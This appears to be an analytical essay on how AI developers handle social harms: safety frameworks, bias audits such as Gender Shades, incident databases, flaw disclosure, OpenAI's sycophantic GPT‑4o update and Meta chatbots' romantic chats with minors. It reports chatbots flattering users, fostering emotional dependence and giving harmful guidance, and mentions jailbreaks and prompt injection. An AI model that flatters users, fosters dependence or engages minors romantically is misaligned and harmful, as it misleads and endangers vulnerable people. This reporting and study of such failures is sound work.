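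Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure and a philosophy that puts catastrophic future risks first, but they don't test either explanation. The need for user data would explain some of the pattern more simply. Anyone with a model can study its behaviour in a laboratory, but studying its effects on users requires records of real conversations. Companies have those records and may not want to publish what they find in them, so published papers are a poor guide to what a company knows about its users. Outside researchers rarely have such records, which may be why universities also wrote so little about addiction and persuasion.

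### Which harms have thresholds

A safety framework goes further than a test report because it specifies in advance which results would require the developer to act. The frameworks of the three best-known developers overlap heavily. OpenAI's lists weapons, hacking and self-improving AI, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers much the same risks. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that can do AI research, and kept cyber attacks under review without a formal threshold.

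Developers' frameworks differ on manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The two companies have similar products and access to much the same research, but they moved in opposite directions within five months, so better evidence about persuasion can't explain both decisions.

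Regulation may explain part of the difference. The EU's code of practice named manipulation as a systemic risk in July 2025, two months before Google DeepMind's change. OpenAI also put manipulation back on a list in its separate document for European and Californian rules. This timing suggests that the code drew both companies' attention to the harm but doesn't prove it, since Google DeepMind could have been preparing its threshold for much longer.

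Google DeepMind's threshold would do little to protect the lonely users in the invented case. The chatbot talks to a man every evening until he stops seeing his friends, but nobody is misusing it, and the harm to each user is small compared with the catastrophes the framework was designed for. None of the three 2025 frameworks had a threshold for emotional dependence, bias, environmental damage or the treatment of data workers.

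Developers have revised their commitments since then. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had eased its safety restrictions. Anthropic's new policy dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. In July, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments, and it graded no company above C+.

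A developer can weaken a commitment without removing a harm from its list, for example by continuing to track cyber attacks while promising less about what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. Developers had usually made no such promise about peripheral harms. But the revisions show that even if advocates persuade a developer to adopt a threshold for emotional dependence, the developer can later rewrite it on its own.

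### A harm with no customers behind it

Harm to animals is a useful extreme case because developers face little of the usual pressure to measure it. Animals aren't customers and can't complain or sue. The EU code lists risks to non-human welfare as an example for developers to consider when identifying systemic risks, but doesn't include them in the four systemic risks it names. If developers measure a harm only when customers or regulators press them to, we would expect them to rarely measure harm to animals.

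Researchers have shown that it is possible to measure whether a language model's answers encourage harm to animals. AnimalHarmBench, a benchmark from 2025, contains several thousand questions about the treatment of animals. Some come from the titles of Reddit posts, and others combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. A language model then judges whether each answer makes harm to animals more or less likely. The results depend on how that model classifies harm, and people disagree about what counts as harm to animals far more than they do about whether a model has helped someone build a weapon. For example, a farmer might see an answer about keeping hens in cages as ordinary advice, while an animal welfare campaigner might see it as encouraging cruelty.

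A developer could reasonably decline to settle that argument for its users and still publish the scores for readers to judge, much as it can publish how a model answers political questions without saying which answers are right. Rules against violent content don't make up for leaving the scores out, because a model that refuses to describe the torture of a cat may still recommend the cheapest way to keep ten thousand chickens without mentioning how it affects them.

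At least one developer, Anthropic, includes the interests of non-human beings among the things its models should weigh, in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The EU code mentions non-human welfare only briefly, and in connection with assessing risks rather than what a model should value. Few customers are likely to have asked for the provision either, so it counts against the strongest version of the theory that only outside pressure matters. But adding a few words to a long document takes little effort. A published score would be better evidence of uptake, and a score that could delay a release would be better still.

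Outside reviews can't show how many developers test for harm to animals. Strauss and colleagues used no search terms for it, and neither the 100 items that Wan and colleagues scored nor the seven categories that Reuel and colleagues used cover it.

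## Audits and incident records: what follows a published finding

Outside researchers publish far more detailed tests of social harms than developers do, but publishing a test doesn't change the product. To find out whether a company responded, someone has to repeat the test months later. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) did this with face analysis software. The products it tested are long out of date, but the study is still the closest thing to a controlled test of what happens when researchers publicly name a company.

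### Three companies named, two left out

In May 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose service is called Face++, sold them to software developers. The project, Gender Shades, used a new set of photographs in which 46% of the people had darker skin, compared with as few as 5% in common test sets. All three services made the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

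Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a practice from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw and then publishes. On 19 December 2017 the three companies received the paper with all company names removed. On 9 February 2018 the *New York Times* reported the results and linked to a version that named them.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a service's error rates for the groups it handled best and worst. For the companies Gender Shades had named, the overall error rates for 2018 are the 2017 rates minus the published reductions.

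| Company | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.37 | Not tested | 8.66% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.60% |

Amazon's and Kairos's systems made no errors on men with lighter skin, so each company's gap equals its error rate on women with darker skin, which was 31.37% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos. In August 2018 both systems were about as accurate overall as the named companies' systems had been fifteen months earlier.

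The paper's summary gives a "17.7% - 30.4% reduction in error" for darker-skinned women. These figures are percentage points, and a reader who takes them for proportions will underestimate the change. IBM improved least, by 17.7 points, but that roughly halved its error rate, from about 35% to 17%.

### How far the comparison holds

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. To match IBM's improvement of 17.7 points, Amazon's service would have had to be wrong about 49% of darker-skinned women in 2017, roughly the error rate of random guessing. Kairos would have needed an error rate of about 40%. The worst of the three named services had an error rate of about 35%, so it is possible but unlikely that Amazon and Kairos improved as much as IBM.

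Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after news that it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos's chief executive had written an article about the problem. Kairos therefore knew about the finding and still had a large gap in August, which suggests that knowledge was not enough, but it may just have been slower. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. If those days are counted from the private notice, Microsoft and Face++ updated their services only eight weeks before the second test, and a test in early June would probably have found no improvement at either.

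The dates also make it hard to separate the effects of the private notice and the publicity. All three updates were released after the newspaper story, though IBM had results from its new version ready when the study came out. The companies had known since December that publication was coming, so they may have started work because of the notice, the deadline or both. Raji and Buolamwini think it also mattered that the study named several competitors at once, since each would look bad if another fixed the problem first. Microsoft and Face++ released their updates a day apart, which fits that idea but could be a coincidence.

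Buolamwini and Gebru had not shared their photographs with any company or the public, which makes it less likely that companies improved their scores by tuning their products to the test. They had published enough detail for others to build a similar set, however, and IBM did. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women with its own version, about a fifth of the 16.97% in the August test, because it counted only answers to which its service assigned at least 99% confidence. A company that measures its own progress can choose a rule like this, which makes the remaining problem look smaller.

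### A bias that was also a bug

Gender Shades may have worked because the companies could read it as a report of a fault in their product, though the study did not test this interpretation. A service that mistakes women for men does its advertised job badly, whatever one thinks about discrimination. Fixing the gap also lowered the overall error rate, so the companies did not have to trade accuracy for fairness. They had engineers who knew how to retrain a model and a routine for releasing new versions. IBM and Microsoft both suggested that more varied training data was important. Similarly, American cities mostly adopted better wording for letters they already sent.

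The *New York Times* would hardly have covered an overall error rate of 6%. The story was news because the errors fell on black women, so the charge of discrimination probably drew the attention, and the technical fault gave engineers something to fix. The companies also responded in ways that had little to do with accuracy. In March 2018 Microsoft announced a committee on AI and ethics, and in May IBM published principles on trust and transparency.

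Critics' other objection was that police could use face recognition to watch or wrongly arrest people. Better accuracy doesn't answer this objection, and may make surveillance more effective. When the American Civil Liberties Union published its own test of Amazon's service, Amazon replied that society would be worse off if it banned technologies because some people might abuse them. The companies made larger concessions only in June 2020, during widespread protests for racial equality. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon announced a pause of at least a year in police use, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until the United States had a federal law governing it. By then several American cities had restricted or banned face recognition, and campaigners and members of Congress had cited Gender Shades in letters.

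The companies fixed the fault in their product within months, but it took more than two years and a national protest movement for them to give up the police as customers. The two demands differed in more than their fit with the core business. Giving up the police also meant losing sales, so the incentive theories would predict the same order.

The repair was also narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM's effort to widen its training data also caused a new problem, because it used Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

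### 962 incidents and five official answers

Most harms from AI are never followed by a second test. At best, a newspaper reports what happened and a volunteer adds the report to a public list. The founders of the AI Incident Database, one of the largest such lists, took the idea from aviation, where investigators' crash reports help the whole industry prevent similar crashes. Since 2023, its editors have also tagged reports that contain a response, meaning an official public answer from whoever allegedly built or used the system.

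Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025. Only 48 had a tagged response. Those 48 incidents had 163 tagged reports between them, and when the researchers read the reports, they found that 97% did not meet the editors' own definition. Five did. (One passage gives the total as 64 instead of 163, but only 163 fits the 97%.)

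Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The maker of a security robot that had run into a toddler in a shopping centre released an incident report, and Google issued a statement after its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The companies could hardly deny what had happened. Each promised to learn from it, but none explained what it had learned or what it would do differently.

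Many of the other tagged reports quoted a company spokesperson responding to a journalist, often by blaming someone else. *Sports Illustrated*'s publisher, accused of running articles by invented authors, blamed the supplier of the articles. A tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its advertising had suggested, and its developer said that customers could adjust the tool themselves.

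The remaining responses came from people who had not caused the harm. At a high school in New Jersey, someone circulated fake, AI-generated nude images of female students. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and one 14-year-old victim and her mother lobbied in Washington. State politicians promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. The database has 21 tagged responses for this incident, and Richards and colleagues don't report that any came from the software's maker.

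Such cases complicate the study's most striking claim, that a response is no more likely when the culprit is known. The same organisation had built and used the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response, which works out at a response rate of about 4%. Neither the developer nor the user was known in 9.4% of all incidents, mostly deepfakes, but in 29% of those with a response, a rate of about 15%. But an unknown culprit can't respond, so the 15% counts protests by parents and politicians, while the 4% includes statements from companies. The figures show that anonymous deepfakes provoke a public reaction, but they are weak evidence of whether companies answer for what they do.

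### Who gets an answer

Richards and colleagues also compared similar incidents to see who received a serious reply. In seven incidents that drew a response, a company had harmed users of a system it both built and ran. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, partly under existing trading and data laws. The replies in the other four were mostly thin, such as an acknowledgement or the temporary removal of a feature. When Microsoft harmed an organisation instead of its users, it opened an inquiry within a month. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and the contrast rests largely on Microsoft's handling of two very different events.

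Incidents involving government use of AI drew even fewer responses. Many involved the police, including one in which a gunshot detection system helped keep an innocent man in jail for nearly a year. The researchers found only one response, covering two incidents. Detroit's police changed their rules on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but continued to defend the technology.

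The database records what people said in public, so neither a published apology nor the lack of a tagged response shows whether a company fixed its product. Raji and Buolamwini could check this with their second test. The editors also began tagging responses only in 2023, and many incidents are older than that.

The list is a poor sample of AI incidents. It depends on news reports, almost all in English, and journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. A few people connected with the database submitted a large share of the reports. One told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when the articles contained nothing new or when time ran out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what counts as an AI "incident", and used its own definition, which includes near misses.

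This problem is worst for slow harms. A car crash has a date, a place and a victim whom a reporter can name. When a man sees his friends a little less each month because he is talking to a chatbot, a reporter has none of these details until something terrible happens, and the story will then probably be about that event rather than his gradual isolation.

### Where a researcher can send a flaw

Researchers can also take a finding directly to the company. Software companies have long had channels for this. Many publish rules on how outsiders should report security bugs, and some pay a reward, called a bug bounty. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked at the rules of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel for 36% of the companies, not even an email address. Only 18% mentioned problems specific to AI, though 48%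 of the companies that provide models did.

The table shows how often the rules explicitly accepted or excluded certain problems.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
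| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept reports of problems that threaten their data or intellectual property, but they are much less willing to accept reports about what the model tells people. Piao and colleagues counted offensive, discriminatory and misleading content in 41% of 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and found that only 5% of companies accept reports about such content. Because the first percentage is of incidents and the second is of companies, a handful of large companies could account for most of the incidents and also be the ones that accept reports. That explanation doesn't fit OpenAI, which accounted for about a fifth of the company mentions in the incidents and whose rules put false information strictly out of scope.

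Eight companies argued that such problems had no demonstrable impact on security, and seven that the model was behaving as expected. Others said that nobody could reproduce the problem reliably or that they had no way to patch it. OpenAI argued that these are not separate faults it can fix directly, and that solving them usually takes substantial research. That is a fair description of language models, which produce false statements so often that paying for each one would quickly become too expensive.

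But this is a reason to exclude such reports from a bounty for security bugs, not to refuse them altogether. Eight companies, including OpenAI, directed researchers to a separate form or address, without a reward. Piao and colleagues could not tell which department reads those messages. On Ocasio's theory, which department reads a report could determine what happens to it.

In 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposed extending the security procedure to other flaws in AI and adding an independent panel to adjudicate. OpenAI took a step in this direction in March 2026 by opening a second bounty, for safety problems that are not security bugs. *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) says the bounty mainly covers AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets and ways of evading account restrictions. To qualify, an attack that hijacks an agent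 must work at least half the time. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

A psychologist with evidence that a chatbot draws people away from their friends would struggle to meet that standard. Even if she could show harm to users, she might have no discrete step to offer. Her evidence might be a difference between two groups of users after six months, which nobody can reproduce on demand, and the remedy might be to change how the model talks in millions of conversations.

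### What happened to the reports

Little public evidence shows what companies do with the reports they receive. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the launch of the safety bounty. A forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, puts the safety bounty's total at six, with recent payments averaging the $250 minimum. The post's details may be unreliable, because it dates the start of the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. Even if the count is right, it could be low because the products are sound, because few researchers know of the programme or because OpenAI rejects most reports. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many reports were submitted.

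Researchers' own accounts suggest that even findings about core harms can go unanswered. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, found a way round the safeguards of a model made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and reported it in October 2025 to the company's address for problems with its models. The report concerned weapons, but he received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, along with the experience of FAR.AI, a non-profit that Adam Gleave runs and that tests models for several developers. Those developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and don't promise to act.

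Both men are campaigning for better channels, and their accounts cover only a few cases from one side. xAI may have fixed the problem without telling anyone. The two men also suggest that a company might stay silent about any kind of harm because acknowledging a report creates a record that a court may later treat as evidence of negligence.

Their comparison of two channels at Anthropic is more informative. To report a jailbreak related to biological or chemical weapons, a researcher must apply to a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anyone can report a jailbreak related to hacking, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company opened the hacking channel after the US government, reportedly worried about the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5, had access to the model suspended. Nobody formally ordered the company to open the channel, so it was voluntary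 in the same limited sense as carmakers' voluntary recalls. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference between the channels better than the severity of the harm does. The order of events supports them, although a company could also have good reason to be more secretive about biological weapons than about hacking.

Reporting a flaw can take a lot of work, even when companies want the report. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) points out that a flaw in one model often exists in others, so a conscientious researcher might have to fill in a dozen different forms, which could take a day or more. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for *FLARE-AI*, the paper behind the project. The systems were hard to find, asked for different information,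 classified harms in incompatible ways and rarely passed reports on.

FLARE-AI presents a free online tool of the same name that turns one set of answers into a report for every developer, security body and incident database concerned. The tool accepts any kind of flaw, so a researcher doesn't have to decide first whether loneliness is a "vulnerability" or an "incident". Only six questions are compulsory. When it came out in July 2026, the tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can bring a finding to more people, which should help with the first stage of uptake, but each developer still decides whether anyone there is responsible for it.

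Some outside evaluators now also treat the two kinds of flaw differently. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, adopted its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. Under the policy, it generally gives developers advance notice of a security vulnerability and will usually wait no more than 60 days before publishing. It classes flattery, manipulation, harm to mental health and the sexual grooming of minors separately, as "behavioral flaws", and decides case by case whether to warn the developer.

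The distinction makes sense for the public. Publishing a security hole before it is fixed helps attackers, while publishing evidence that a chatbot flatters its users mostly helps people choose another chatbot. The distinction also affects how developers can respond. The companies in Gender Shades had 52 days between the private notice and the newspaper story, and IBM used the time to prepare a better version. A developer that first learns of a finding from the press has no time beforehand to prepare either a fix or a denial.

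## Case reports from AI developers: flattery, emotional dependence, minors and sexual images

OpenAI had plenty of time to prepare for findings about emotional dependence, because its staff were already arguing about the subject in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Replika, a company that built on OpenAI's language models, offered chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the arguments that followed, drawing on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

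Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues agreed that supplying Replika was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for "adult content".

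This dealt with one customer and one kind of content, but people can also become dependent on a chatbot that never mentions sex. The new rule covered only other companies' products, and OpenAI released its own chatbot in late 2022. Krueger later told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". People tend to remember the warnings that came true, but a court could check this claim against the memos and Slack messages in which staff had argued.

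### A promise of further study

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice for ChatGPT that sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published that August, quotes a similar remark, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such cases seemed benign but said it intended to study emotional reliance further.

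The same document shows how differently OpenAI treated persuasion, which was then still in its safety framework. To test persuasion by voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states, compared GPT‑4o with human speakers and rated it borderline "medium". A rating above "medium" would have prevented its release. Emotional reliance appeared near the end, in a discussion of possible effects on society that also covered health advice and African languages. OpenAI did not rate the model on emotional reliance, so no result on it could have delayed the release.

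OpenAI kept its promise to study the subject. Some of its safety researchers joined a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with expertise in how people use computers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers used a language model to look for 25 kinds of emotional signal, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name, in more than 3 million conversations, and no person read them. They also surveyed 4,076 users and ran a 28-day trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT under different instructions.

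Most of the conversations were neutral or practical. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and the heaviest users reported more dependence and less contact with other people. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with a voice version had somewhat better emotional wellbeing than those who typed, a better result for voice than the researchers had feared.

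The finding about voice is stronger than the one about heavy use, because the researchers assigned the voice versions but largely let people choose how long they talked. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. People who were lonelier at the start did tend to have worse results. A weakness of the survey is that it reached users through a pop-up on the website, although the voice feature had at first been available only on phones.

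One idea from the study was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it, and some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea made no progress for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected, and ChatGPT had break reminders by late August 2025.

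The critics were right that a month-long study can't show that very long sessions harm people. But a reminder costs little and is easy to remove, so it shouldn't need the same proof as, say, a daily time limit. The finding reached the third stage, measurement, but went no further because there was no procedure for using the researchers' result in a product decision.

OpenAI received a second kind of evidence that March, when the study appeared online. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other leaders got emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. The team that searched ChatGPT conversations for problems looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

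### How a chatbot learned to flatter

The next month OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early view was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

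A small change in how the training signals are weighted can be enough to push a model towards flattery. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total and the ratings for 30%, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, although the main signal still scores the honest answer higher and counts for more than the ratings.

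OpenAI had several chances to notice the update's sycophancy before the launch. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Research on emotional reliance existed but had not "become part of the deployment process". OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were more likely to come back daily, and by then the return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

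Some of the expert testers whose job was to talk to the model before each launch warned that it "felt" slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results, and it launched the update. In its own account, OpenAI calls this the wrong decision and says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" at the time.

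Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the decision very well. OpenAI's written rules for the model already prohibited sycophancy, its specialists recognised the problem, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The warning also reached the people making the decision. They overruled it because it was an opinion that conflicted with the numbers, and nobody had agreed beforehand how much such an opinion should count. The numbers also happened to support what the product team wanted. An honest belief that users know what is good for them would have led to the same decision, and the published accounts don't show whether that belief or the team's own preference was the motive.

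OpenAI acted quickly after the launch. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Users had noticed the flattery at once. When one jokingly proposed a café selling soggy cereal, ChatGPT responded that the idea had potential. Like the companies in Gender Shades, OpenAI faced a visible fault in its main product, and it had a replacement ready.

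The March version that OpenAI had just restored was flattering too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Restoring an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI therefore fixed only the part of the problem that it could fix without losing those improvements, and hundreds of millions of people went back to the March version.

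### Promises and practice

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when it had only rough measures or testers' impressions. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give expert testers more weight and offer users an optional early trial. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former government technologists, pointed out that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

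The brief also suggests a different cause for the failure. OpenAI had dissolved a safety team in May 2024, and according to the *Financial Times* it had cut the time and resources for safety testing shortly before the update. The dissolved team worked on controlling future AI far more capable than people, so losing it probably didn't affect tests for flattery. Rushed testing is a more plausible cause, although longer testing would also have missed the problem if no test measured flattery.

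In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT‑5, which was less flattering than GPT‑4o. The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) then acknowledged that safeguards that worked in short exchanges could weaken in long ones. A model might first suggest a helpline but later give an answer its training was supposed to prevent.

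Some of this work began before the lawsuit. In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, presented colleagues with plans for protecting vulnerable users, and afterwards some of them told him about relatives or friends who had struggled. But the timing suggests that the lawsuit affected what the company told the public. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to publish after its next major update, but did so earlier because of "recent heartbreaking cases".

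In October 2025 OpenAI published figures suggesting that an updated GPT‑5 responds much better to signs of emotional reliance, though the size of the improvement depends on who judged the responses.

| How OpenAI measured it | Compared with | Fall in undesired answers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent real conversations | GPT‑5 as of August | About 80% |
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT‑5 | 94% (from 50% of answers to 3%) |
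| Ratings by clinicians | GPT‑4o | 42% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement, although their comparison with GPT‑4o should have been the easiest for the new model. OpenAI had said in August that GPT‑5 was already better than GPT‑4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The clinicians may have judged harder conversations, or the automated test may be easier to satisfy, since it checks answers against OpenAI's own description of good behaviour. The missing test mattered because OpenAI had described GPT‑5 as a meaningful improvement in August, but on the new test two months later, the previous GPT‑5 answered only half of the difficult conversations as it should.

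With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, the 0.15% who showed signs of heightened attachment would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though some people will be in more than one group. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, since a product with that many users will have many who are already unwell.

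Outside researchers confirmed part of the improvement. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT‑5 better than GPT‑4o at recognising mental health problems, though it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT team also found a significant improvement, but thought the model still responded poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots, which is the weakness that matters most for emotional dependence.

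In October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had said in August that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. A target for daily users is compatible with that statement, but people who depend on ChatGPT to get through each day count towards it.

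### Whether the changes lasted

OpenAI's handling of GPT‑4o is a useful test of how firmly it held to the changes. It removed the model when GPT‑5 came out in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because users complained. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026. By then 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Users objected that the newer GPT‑5.2 lacked the old model's warmth, partly because of safeguards that discouraged the relationships they had formed. The objections show that a remedy for dependence can hurt people who are already dependent. OpenAI may have retired the model partly to save the cost of running it, and not only for safety.

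The legal pressure also continued. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), a court had combined several mental health cases into one California proceeding by late February, and the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI was also building tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. These tests address the weakness that OpenAI had admitted in August and the Stanford psychiatrists had noticed.

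OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* later included the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18, and a mental health test in which simulated users try to make the model behave badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports six categories of tests for under-18s, including emotional reliance. Astra did better than its predecessor in all six. OpenAI trained it not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. It is also not supposed to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age.

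Emotional reliance had therefore remained part of OpenAI's published testing for almost a year. These tests score the model's answers to deliberately difficult examples, so they can't measure how often teenagers become dependent on it.

The promise to block launches is the hardest to verify. OpenAI has not publicly identified any model it held back because of flattery or emotional reliance. Perhaps every model passed, or the company fixed the ones that failed without mentioning it. OpenAI did hold back GPT‑6.1 Astra over other risks, and said so publicly.

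### Meta and romantic chats with children

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Staff from the legal, public policy and engineering departments had approved it, as had the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples permitting this were errors that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

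Meta already had reason to review its rules, because the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in April that the company's chatbots would take part in sexual role play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured but added restrictions.

Court evidence later suggested that staff had objected much earlier. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages filed in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general over the safety of children on the company's platforms. Child safety staff had warned in early 2024 against romantic chatbots that minors could use. According to the messages, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted looser limits than staff had proposed, and employees said he had rejected a way for parents to turn the chatbots off. Meta replied that the state had picked out documents to give a misleading impression.

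If the messages are representative, Meta noticed the finding and had a child safety team responsible for it, which raised the problem and got its objections to the top of the company. Theories of attention and learning explain little about such a case, because the executives understood the objections and preferred a less restricted product, whether for commercial reasons or because they thought the staff too cautious.

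Meta responded quickly to outside pressure. A US senator opened an investigation the day after the August report. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and would limit which AI characters they could use. In October it announced parental controls. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use its general assistant.

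Parents would therefore get something like the off-switch that staff had wanted about two years earlier. Meta described the suspension as temporary, so it alone is not evidence of a lasting change. Meta's detailed rules for its chatbots are also internal, and the old ones became public only through a leak. To check the new ones, outsiders have to pose as teenagers and see what the chatbots say.

### xAI and the undressed photographs

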